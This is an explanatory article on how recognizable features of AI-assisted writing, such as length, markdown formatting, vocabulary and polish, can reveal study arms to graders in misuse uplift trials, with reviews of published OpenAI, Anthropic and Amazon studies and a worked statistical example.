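# How Recognizable AI Writing Can Unblind Graders in Misuse Uplift Studies

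## Why should graders not know which participants had AI help?

A human uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without access to an AI model to measure how much that access changes what they can do. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many uplift studies concern ordinary work such as programming, customer service or legal research. In a misuse uplift study, researchers want to know whether a model would make it easier for someone to do serious harm, for example with a biological agent or a cyberattack. They cannot recruit real attackers, so they give students or professionals a task that stands in for part of the harmful one.

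Misuse uplift studies are usually randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign each participant to an LLM arm or a control arm. Both arms may use the internet, but only the LLM arm may use the model. Everyone gets the same task and, in the studies relevant here, submits a piece of writing, such as a plan or a laboratory protocol, for expert graders to score. The uplift is the mean score in the LLM arm minus the mean score in the control arm. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able and motivated at the start, so a difference too large to be luck is evidence that access to the model caused it.

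Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term "uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find that people do no better with the model. Uplift also has no settled definition, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). That paper recommends deriving a definition from an explicit account of the risk and measuring success at several points along a protocol. A difference in mean expert score is only one way to measure uplift, and it depends heavily on the graders' judgment.

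Suppose a study has 120 participants, 60 in an LLM arm and 60 in a control arm. To keep the example harmless, each participant writes a plan for finding out which of three composts is best for tomato seedlings, and horticulturists grade every plan from 0 to 10. If the LLM arm averages 6.0 and the control arm 5.0, the uplift is 1 point. The sample size is realistic. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and the median sample in the studies they discussed was 110.

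An inaccurate uplift estimate can do damage because people act on it. The EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, New York and California have passed laws that require developers to report their safety evaluations, and several developers have promised to add safeguards when a model crosses a risk threshold. Uplift studies are part of the evidence for such decisions. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, a developer's internal uplift study usually informs the risk assessment of one model or model family. If graders' scores understate the uplift, the developer may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Scores that overstate the uplift may lead the developer to restrict a model that adds little to what a search engine already offers.

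### Who can be kept in the dark

Blinding means withholding information from people involved in a study when that information could influence the results. In an uplift study, the key information is which arm each participant was in. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists as many as eleven groups that a medical trial might blind, from pharmacists to the writers of the final paper. It treats blinding as a matter of degree, so blinding some groups is worthwhile even when others must know the arm. The groups that matter most in an uplift study are the participants, the graders and the analysts.

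Participants nearly always know which arm they are in because they can tell whether they are using a chatbot. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that blinding participants is often infeasible for this reason. Participants' results may therefore depend partly on what they believe the model can do for them, which is called an expectancy effect. Someone given a famous model, for example, might work with more confidence or stop checking its answers. Blinding the graders or the analysts does not remove this effect. It is a problem for researchers who want to isolate the model's capability, but real users have expectations too, so researchers studying what happens when people get access may reasonably leave it in.

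Analysts are much easier to blind than graders. A colleague can relabel the arms "A" and "B", so the analyst can decide which participants to exclude and which statistical test to run before learning which arm used the model.

Blinding graders is simple in principle, because they never need to meet the participants. It is also important. As Monaghan and colleagues explain, randomization makes the groups similar at the start of a trial but does not stop people from interpreting the two groups' outcomes differently at the end. They cite a meta-analysis by Hróbjartsson and others of trials with measurement-scale outcomes, a category that includes scores from 0 to 10. It found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effects by 68% on average. That figure comes from medicine, though, and does not show how knowing about AI help would affect graders' scores, or even in which direction.

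The standard advice for uplift studies is to keep graders from knowing which participants had AI help. In its sixteenth guideline, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report who was blinded in each role and state openly when blinding was impossible. For work graded by people, it recommends removing metadata, putting the pieces in random order, and using graders who have no other part in the study.

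These steps hide the arm only if a grader cannot work it out from the writing, and the sixteenth guideline includes no step for changing the writing. Suppose the organizers of the compost study remove names, file names and dates, then shuffle the 120 plans. If most plans from the LLM arm have bold headings and flawless grammar, and most control plans look like hurried notes, a horticulturist who has used a chatbot can tell which arm many of the plans came from. This loss of blinding is called unblinding. Here it happens through style cues, which are features of presentation that differ between the arms and that a grader can notice.

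### The same problem in drug trials

Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem, which they call functional unblinding. A drug's effects can reveal who received it, even when the placebo looks identical. Psychedelic drugs are the extreme case, since a patient who hallucinates for several hours can be fairly sure they received the drug. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warned in its draft guidance *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023) that the therapist in the room can usually deduce the treatment too by watching the patient. The agency finalized the guidance in July 2026. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026), the final version names raters among the people at risk of functional unblinding and recommends central raters who do not know which treatment each patient received.

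Milder drugs can have the same effect. Antibodies against Alzheimer's disease sometimes cause abnormalities that show up on brain scans. According to *Potential impact of unblinding on observed treatment effects in Alzheimer's disease trials*, 70% to 100% of these events give someone at least a hint of which treatment the patient received. In the systematic review *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments*, only 28 of 819 trial reports (3%) described a method to avoid unblinding patients or care providers.

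When participants and staff can tell which treatment was given, separate raters can score the outcomes, but they may still guess the treatment. Two psilocybin trials used such raters, with niacin, a vitamin that causes flushing, as the comparison. In *Psilocybin Therapy for Clinicians With Symptoms of Depression From Frontline Care*, participants and the staff who sat with them could tell the two substances apart with complete accuracy after two hours, so the researchers had the main outcome scored by raters who had no contact with the therapists. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, the researchers also asked the blinded rater to guess which substance each patient had received. Eight days after the dose, the rater guessed correctly for 12 of 17 patients in the psilocybin group and 15 of 17 in the niacin group. The total was 27 of 34 (79%),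 compared with about 17 expected by chance.

It is unclear what that rater relied on. The patients may have accidentally given clues, or the rater may have noticed who had improved. Monaghan and colleagues mention a similar ambiguity in surveys that ask people to guess their treatment, since a correct guess can reflect a hunch about whether the treatment worked. *Comparative efficacy of placebos in short-term antidepressant trials for major depression* describes a re-analysis of an antidepressant trial, which found that active treatments had a larger benefit over placebo among patients whose clinicians guessed that they were on an active treatment. Here too, the clinicians' belief may have raised the ratings, or good results may have prompted the belief.

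Blinding is in one respect harder in uplift studies than in drug trials. A trial organizer can keep the rater out of the room while the drug takes effect and have them interview the patient a week later. A grader in an uplift study has to read the participant's plan, which contains the style cues that can reveal AI help.

### Three reasons why a score might differ

Here are two versions of a plan for the compost experiment. A participant might have written the first in a hurry:

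> Get 30 tomato seeds out of one packet and put 10 in each of the 3 composts, one to a pot. Same size pots, all on the same windowsill. Turn them every day so they get even light, 50 ml water each every other day. After 4 weeks measure how tall they are with a ruler and work out the average for each compost. If one didnt come up write it down and leave it out of the average.

The second has the look of chatbot output:

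> **Setup.** Sow 30 tomato seeds from a single packet, one per pot, with 10 pots for each of the three composts. Use pots of equal size and keep them all on the same windowsill.
>
> **Care.** Rotate the pots daily to provide even light, and give each one 50 ml of water every other day.
>
> **Measurement.** After four weeks, measure the height of each seedling with a ruler and calculate the mean for each compost. Record any seed that failed to germinate and exclude it from the mean.

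Anyone who followed either version would do the same things with the same seeds. Suppose a grader gives the first version 5.0 but, with no suspicion that AI was involved, would give the second 5.5 because it is easier to follow and seems more careful. (These scores are invented.) That half point is the direct style effect, which is the change in a text's score caused by its presentation, whatever the grader believes about its origin.

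If the grader now notices the bold headings and concludes that a chatbot wrote the second version, they might lower its score to 5.2, feeling that the participant did little of the work. Another grader might raise it to 5.8, assuming that a strong model probably got the details right. The text is the same in both cases. The shift of −0.3 or +0.3 is the belief effect, written δ (delta), which is the change in a text's score caused only by the grader's belief that AI helped to write it.

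Neither effect improves the plan, because neither changes its content. A participant with a model might improve the content by adding advice to mix the pots of the three composts along the windowsill, because one end may be warmer and a compost placed only at the warm end would look better than it is. This removes a real flaw, and a competent grader might give a full point for it. The study is trying to detect this kind of improvement.

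In the LLM arm, all three effects can apply to the same plan. With the extra advice, the polished presentation and a grader who disapproves of AI help, the score is 5.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 6.2. That is 1.2 points higher than the hurried version, and content accounts for 1.0 of those points. Adding the effects is a simplification, because they may interact. For instance, some graders may like good presentation only until they suspect that an AI wrote it.

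A row of bold headings can cause both the direct style effect and the belief effect, but only the belief effect is a form of unblinding. A grader who had never heard of language models would be blind to the arm and have no belief effect, yet would still score the tidier plan half a point higher. Better blinding cannot remove that preference, because it does not depend on knowing the arm. The direct style effect is a problem with what the score measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats it as a threat to validity that arises when AI raises scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity", and the natural remedy is a scoring guide that gives no points for presentation. However, the effect is not always an error. If people make fewer mistakes when they follow a well-organized plan, some of that half point reflects a real advantage.

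The belief effect is harder to excuse. Unlike participants' expectations, a grader's opinion about who wrote a plan has no counterpart outside the study, because the seedlings will grow or fail regardless of it. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* makes a related point about expectations in psychedelic trials, where patients' hopes can be regarded as part of how the treatment works. Even a suspicion that only makes the grader read more closely is a problem if it mainly affects one arm.

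The last condition matters because a belief effect does not distort the uplift if it is equally large in both arms. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives* illustrates this with an imaginary trial of 200 patients, half taking a cough medicine and half a placebo. If 50 patients in each group believe they are taking the medicine, the placebo effect is the same in both groups and cancels when the groups are compared. The same holds for the compost study. Suppose graders suspect AI help in 30 of the 60 plans in each arm, and suspicion changes a plan's score by δ in either arm. Both means then shift by half of δ, so the difference between them does not change, even if the graders are often wrong. If style cues lead graders to suspect the LLM arm more often, the two shifts no longer cancel, and the measured uplift includes part of δ.

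## How have published uplift studies blinded their graders?

OpenAI and Amazon have both reported that the experts who scored their participants' written work did not know which arm it came from. Anthropic has run several similar trials but mostly does not say whether its graders knew the arm. They may have known, which would be a serious weakness, or Anthropic may have blinded them without reporting it. None of the grading procedures described below includes a record of graders' guesses about the arm, so readers cannot tell whether officially blind graders stayed blind.

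All of these studies asked experts to score a document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) instead measured how novices did on laboratory tasks, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how they did on computer-based biology tasks. Both are discussed later, with the alternative designs.

### A hidden label and a visible difference in length

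The best-known early study is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with model access used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI gave everyone the same five research tasks and collected roughly 500 written answers.

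Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, designed the tasks and scoring rubrics and supplied the graders. One expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. Access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and mean completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

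OpenAI covers blinding in one sentence of the report, saying that the human graders did not see whether a model had helped with a response. It also observes that answers from participants with model access tended to be longer and to include more task-relevant details. OpenAI suggests this may be because a language model produces long answers that are likely to contain a lot of relevant information, while someone searching the web may find a detail, consider it important and still not record it. In the compost study, a control participant might read that seedlings need good drainage and choose pots with holes but never mention the holes, while a participant with a chatbot would probably paste in the whole list of pot requirements. OpenAI says more research is needed to show whether the higher completeness scores reflect better answers or just more writing.

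OpenAI's concern here is the direct style effect, and it does not discuss length as a style cue. Someone who reads hundreds of answers to the same five questions will notice that some are long and thorough and others are brief. If they also know that chatbots tend to write at length, they can start guessing which arm each answer came from. The statement that graders did not see the arm would still be true, even if they had guessed it.

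It is unknown how often this happened. OpenAI reports no guesses by graders about which arm an answer came from, no attempt to make the answers look alike, and no figures for the difference in length. The damage may have been limited, however. The rubrics awarded points for specific content, and a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for later steps that depended on it, so a grader's general impression had less influence on the score. Length was also an imperfect guide to the arm. A "small but significant fraction" of participants in the model arm either never used the model or relied on it exclusively, and the answers of those who never used it would have looked like control answers.

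The second grader offers limited protection, because an expert who confirms a colleague's score instead of scoring the answer afresh is likely to stay close to it, and both experts read the same text with the same cues. Even if many guesses were correct, they could have biased the result in either direction, so the study does not show whether 0.88 is too high or too low.

### Trials that leave the graders' knowledge unstated

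The research organization RAND also published a study in 2024, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarize in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND randomly assigned 15 teams playing attackers to write plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). The summary does not cover what RAND's graders knew.

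That gap is typical of how the field compares its studies. Gupta and colleagues compare eleven uplift studies, including their own, in a table with columns for sample size, design, statistical methods and main finding. It has no column for blinding, and only the entry for their own study mentions it. When developers explain why their results differ from RAND's, they do not discuss blinding either. OpenAI cites its larger sample, different rubric and tasks, and research-only version of GPT-4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites the improvement in models since 2023. These explanations are plausible, but some of the difference could also come from graders recognizing AI help more easily in one study than in another.

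The Anthropic article describes controlled trials with the Claude 4 models, released in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Plans written with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures (errors serious enough to make a plan fail). Gupta and colleagues report that each condition had 8 to 10 participants and that the mean score with Claude Opus 4 was 2.53 times that of the control group. The article does not mention whether the experts knew who had used Claude, but it is a short piece for general readers, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Anthropic blinded them.

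Scores from such trials influence Anthropic's decisions. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that participants in an expert trial scored substantially higher with this model than with earlier ones. Anthropic took the result as a sign that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next risk threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a trial in more detail. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve also had Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had the model produce five protocols on its own. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared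 with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not say who graded the protocols or what the graders knew.

Blinding would have been hard to maintain in this trial if the same graders read everything, because the five protocols the model wrote alone would have shown them what its unedited prose looks like. However, a grader's beliefs about who wrote a protocol can bias a list of critical failures less than a general quality score, because each fatal error is either present or absent. A suspicious grader may still search harder for one.

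But a detailed rubric does not remove the influence of length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports an example from an automated test with no human participants. On one long task, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.81 of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to answers that were typically shorter than those of another earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and often skipped small sub-steps that the rubric rewarded. It does not regard the drop as a real loss of ability. OpenAI found the reverse effect, with longer answers scoring higher, but both developers suspected that the scores partly measured how much was written.

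The June document also describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. External experts graded their work independently, and Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group. In describing the design, Anthropic mentions an "uplift rubric" but not blinding. The uplift scale Anthropic printed in April runs from 0 (no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). If the chemistry graders used a similar scale, they were rating the model's contribution, which is hard to do without knowing that a model was involved.

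In one trial, the graders evidently knew that the participants had access to AI. For the April document, Anthropic gave ten biologists access to Claude Mythos Preview and asked external experts to judge, among other things, how much the model had improved each plan. The trial had no control arm, so the graders did not have to guess which arm a plan came from. Their opinions about AI could still have affected their scores, but the size of any such effect can't be measured without a control group.

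Developers have good reason to leave out details that might help someone do harm, and OpenAI withheld its task list and rubrics for that reason. But a sentence about what the graders knew would reveal nothing dangerous, so developers more likely leave out blinding details for lack of space. A system card for a new model can run to 300 pages, with a page or less for each trial.

### Editing the plans before grading

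Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, used the most elaborate blinding procedure. They collected plans across the four CBRN domains from 527 participants with little training in the relevant sciences. One group planned with only the internet, and another used an unreleased model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on a second day. The researchers gave the model a false name so that nobody could identify its developer.

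The 67 graders did not know whether a plan came from someone with model access. At least four of them scored each plan, two for its technical content and two for its practical side. Another expert joined when scores differed widely, for example by 3 or more points on a 0-to-10 scale.

Besides hiding the label, Amazon's study had participants type their plans into a structured form, in the first person and the future tense, after seeing a sample plan that showed the expected level of detail. At the end of each session, a facilitator checked the plan and removed accidental disclosures such as "the LLM told me...". The study also instructed its technical graders not to penalize a plan for using basic bullet points instead of long descriptions, provided that it covered the necessary steps and they were fairly sure the writer could have added detail with more time.

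The form and the required narrative style probably removed some of the most obvious cues, such as bold headings and a chatbot's habit of addressing the reader. In the compost study, both plans would have to begin with something like "I will sow 30 tomato seeds". But facilitators did not rewrite the plans, so differences in vocabulary, grammar and length could remain. A participant could also ask the model to write in the required style. The instruction about bullet points addresses the direct style effect but does not stop a grader from guessing which group a plan came from.

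Some features of the design may have created new cues. The third group produced two versions of each plan, and the paper does not specify whether one expert could receive both. An expert who did could easily infer which version was the revision, and therefore which had involved the model. The experts also rated model-assisted plans on a separate four-point scale of expertise. If they did not rate control plans on this scale, the extra question would have revealed the arm. The facilitators, who must have known which participants had the model, also edited the plans before grading. Removing a phrase about an LLM is harmless, but any other improvement they made in only one arm would count as uplift.

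Gupta and colleagues report neither graders' guesses about which arm each participant was in nor a comparison of the two arms' writing. These omissions matter because a style effect of half a point, like the one in the compost example, would be half the minimum difference that counted as material uplift. The difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, or 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, both when participants planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise. Only the radiological domain met this standard, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

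The table compares the trials whose grading these reports describe. "Not stated" means that the description of the trial does not mention the point.

| Trial | Groups compared | Graders | Did graders know the arm? | Steps against style cues | Arm guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Internet; internet and model | Experts from Gryphon Scientific | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Internet; internet and model | Biodefense experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
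| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, protocols | Internet; internet and one of two models; model alone | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, scenarios | None (everyone had the model) | External experts | Evidently yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, chemistry | Internet; internet and model | External experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
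| Gupta and colleagues, unreleased model | Internet; internet and model; revision with model | 67 technical and operational experts | No | Fixed narrative form; disclosures removed | Not stated |

### What the guidance asks for

A study can follow current guidance closely and still have graders who recognize AI writing. The sixteenth guideline in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* does not address cues in the text itself. It also does not call for asking graders whether they could tell that AI was used, which is necessary to find out.

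The same guideline recommends measuring how well graders agree, with a minimum such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Measuring agreement is useful for other reasons, but it cannot detect unblinding. Suppose two horticulturists both recognize chatbot prose and take 0.3 points off every plan that contains it. Their scores will agree very well, but the LLM arm's average will still be too low.

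*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires less. For tests that people grade, a report must describe the grading instructions and state whether grading was blinded. For full credit, it must also give the number of graders per item and explain how disagreements were settled. The standard was written for benchmarks, in which a model answers questions by itself, and its sample wording describes graders who do not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, covering task design, recruitment, control groups and training in AI use, but not blinding graders or style cues.

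It comes closest to the subject in a footnote about question formats, which mentions that language models may make up for limited knowledge with strong writing when questions are open-ended. That is a warning about the direct style effect. A study can meet the blinding requirement simply by stating that its graders were blinded, even if every grader could tell which answers came from a model.

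## Which features of a text reveal that AI helped to write it?

Studies have measured differences between human and model writing in length, formatting, vocabulary and polish. Most of these studies compare text written entirely by people with text written entirely by a model. Participants in an uplift study usually hand in a mixture of the two, so the differences a grader sees are likely to be smaller.

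### Length and formatting

Models tend to write more than people do, as OpenAI noticed when it compared its two arms. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 413 questions about US law. The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 990 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2,320. Of the thirteen models, only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys, at about 350 words. The researchers read a sample of the answers and found that most of the extra text was section headers, background and undisputed legal points. A chatbot planning the compost experiment might likewise explain why seedlings need light before saying where to put the pots.

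Chatbots write long, heavily formatted answers partly because of how developers train them. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to write the kind people prefer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a common concern that this favors longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, a model trained on English-language preferences wrote much longer answers than the ones people had compared, with many more headings, bold phrases and list items.

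In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that shows people two anonymous models' answers and asks which is better. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19% when the researchers accounted for other formatting, and to 11% when they also accounted for length and language. Bold text, lists and length tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

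Chatbots usually format text in markdown, a notation in which asterisks mark bold type and hash signs mark headings. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) attributes this partly to training data from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in markdown. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays and counted headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 used about six of these per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 about one and GPT-5.4 none. When Freeburg added an instruction to write only flowing prose, every model dropped nearly all formatting, so a participant can remove this cue with one sentence. However, a model that writes plain essays may still put headings in a technical plan.

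The long dash is already an unreliable sign of AI writing, though a popular one. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 long dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. A grader who relied on dashes would miss most of GPT-5.4's essays and suspect some human authors.

### Vocabulary and grammar

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) found 379 words that could appear in a paper on almost any subject, such as "delves" and "potential", and that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. A follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), used these words to estimate how many papers had AI help.

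The change appears even in ordinary words such as "these". Holzwarth and colleagues extrapolated the word's 2018–2022 trend and expected it in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Suppose that a share β of abstracts had AI help. Even if all of those contained "these", the overall share would be 0.33(1 − β) + β, so β must be at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, for the total to reach 0.50. The researchers combined many words to estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers had AI help.

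A word that reveals a trend across thousands of papers may be weak evidence about any one of them. If 68% of abstracts had AI help, "these" would appear in about 58% of the assisted abstracts and 33% of the others. Given equal numbers of assisted and unassisted abstracts, someone who guessed "AI" whenever they saw the word would be right only a little over 60% of the time.

Rarer words can be stronger evidence. Reinhart and colleagues compared six models with human writers on 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Models trained to follow instructions also used two to five times as many present participial clauses as humans did (as in "the seedlings grow taller, *suggesting* a richer compost")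 and up to twice as many nouns made from verbs or adjectives. A classifier choosing among seven possible sources for a text, human or one of the six models, was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance.

Models newer than GPT-4o have other habits. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. All nine used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often used lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need living ones. A plan containing the phrase "uneven light eats the comparison" would show both habits. The researchers suggest that training for mathematics and code rewards compact phrasing over clarity. To test this, they trained a model with a penalty for length, and its language became less like that of humans.

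These habits can fade within one model generation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read. The habits also vary between models released at about the same time. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six models the same prompts and found that contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to 30,000 per million words. A list of telltale words or habits is therefore useful only for the models it came from.

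### Polish

AI-assisted text often looks carefully edited. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) measured this by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories. The number of commas rose by 67%, the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%, and contractions fell by 31%. The originals and rewrites also differed in average word length, with a Cohen's d of 1.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread within each group, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

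The rewrites also resembled one another more than the originals did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variation between stories on 78% of the 58 features tested. When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice, the changes shrank by about a third but mostly went in the same direction.

One explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer prose that seems polished. Utami and Sasano (2026) attribute this explanation to Juzek and Ward in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, a study of the traces that an author's native language leaves in English, such as unusual use of "a" and "the". A classifier choosing among eight languages and varieties of English identified the author's correctly for 73% of research abstracts from 2015 or earlier, but only 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Its accuracy fell further when recent models rewrote the abstracts. Most of the decline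 between the two periods came before ChatGPT, when machine translation improved, so polished English doesn't always mean that a chatbot was involved.

How much polish stands out depends on how participants would have written without help. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that recent models use a narrower vocabulary than news writers, but van Nuenen's rewrites had a richer vocabulary than the original stories. A hurried student's plan is probably more like the original stories, while a practiced biologist's protocol may already look edited.

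### Editing, consulting and copying

Participants weaken the cues when they edit the model's text, but many remain. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters to sound like their own writing. On an automated measure of similarity, editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations toward each person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone, by 1.43 standard deviations. The participants felt that the edited texts represented them just as well as their unassisted writing, so they probably overlooked many of the remaining cues. People in an uplift study have less reason to edit for style, since their goal is a good plan.

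Rewording the model's advice from scratch probably removes more of these features. When Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, most of the unusual features became less common, although the meaning stayed roughly the same.

Some participants who have access to an LLM never paste in any of its text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 45 people wrote an essay without a model and 55 could use one as they liked. In the second group, 28 people used the model only for information or advice, or not at all, and their essays resembled the control essays. The heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster, with about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives than the control essays. Participants chose how to use the model, so these two groups of users may have differed in other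 ways. But this suggests that in some studies, half of the LLM arm may show few style cues.

Copying makes control texts look more like AI writing. A control participant who copies a paragraph from a well-edited web page submits polished prose, and AI may have helped write the page. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2025, more than half of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help in their methods sections, which someone writing a laboratory protocol would look up. For a random 255-word passage from those sections, the estimate was 32%.

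### Comparing many texts

A grader who reads all 120 compost plans can compare them, while a grader who reads only one has to decide whether it sounds like AI in general. Even without ever having seen a list of AI words, a grader who compares the plans may notice that about half share the same structure, even tone and recurring phrases. One careless heading or leftover remark from the chatbot would then suggest which group had access to the model.

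Uplift studies make such sorting easier because everyone in the LLM arm usually has the same model and the same task, so their texts share that model's distinctive habits. A grader could notice these shared habits even if the model is new or unreleased and the grader has never seen its writing before. Editing does not fully prevent this, since Baumler and colleagues found that a person's edited text was more like other people's edited texts than like that person's own unassisted writing.

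### How weak cues add up

Suppose control plans in the compost study average 400 words and LLM-arm plans average 520, with a standard deviation of 150 words in each arm. The gap is 120/150 = 0.8 standard deviations, so d = 0.8. The best rule for guessing from length alone is to guess "LLM" for any plan longer than 460 words, the midpoint between the averages. Each average is d/2 = 0.4 standard deviations from this cutoff, so the chance that a plan falls on the correct side is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ(0.4) is 0.66, so the rule is right 66% of the time.

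Now add formatting with d = 0.6 and polish with d = 1.0. (All three values are invented.) The ideal guesser standardizes each cue, multiplies it by its own d and adds up the results. If the cues are independent, the arms' average totals differ by the sum of the squared d values, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives

d(combined) = √(0.8² + 0.6² + 1.0²) = √2 ≈ 1.41.

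| Cue | d | Correct guesses by an ideal guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | 66% |
| Formatting | 0.6 | 62% |
| Polish | 1.0 | 69% |
| All three, if independent | 1.41 | 76% |

The calculation assumes that the arms are the same size and that each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both. Formatting often breaks the second assumption, because many plans have no headings while a few have a dozen. The guesser must also know where the halfway line lies and how much weight each cue deserves, which a grader can learn roughly by reading many plans but not from just one. Graders are unlikely to weigh these cues perfectly, though they may use others that the calculation leaves out.

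Independence is the least realistic assumption. Long plans tend to have more headings, even among plans from the same arm, so the headings partly repeat what the length has already shown. For two cues with correlation r within each arm, the combined value is

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂)/(1 − r²).

If length and formatting were independent, together they would give d = 1.0. With a correlation of r = 0.5 between them, they give only 0.83, hardly more than length alone. Adding polish, still independent of both, brings the total to 1.30 and the share of correct guesses to 74%. Correlated cues usually add less than independent ones, but they can add more. For example, if longer plans within each arm had fewer headings, a plan that was both long and full of headings would be especially strong evidence of AI help.

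The guesser's accuracy falls further when participants in the LLM arm don't use the model's text. Suppose that half of the LLM arm writes exactly like the control arm. With the three independent cues, the guesser correctly identifies the arm for 76% of the control plans and 76% of the plans with AI text, but for only 24% of the LLM-arm plans without it. Its accuracy is then 50% for the LLM arm and 63% overall.

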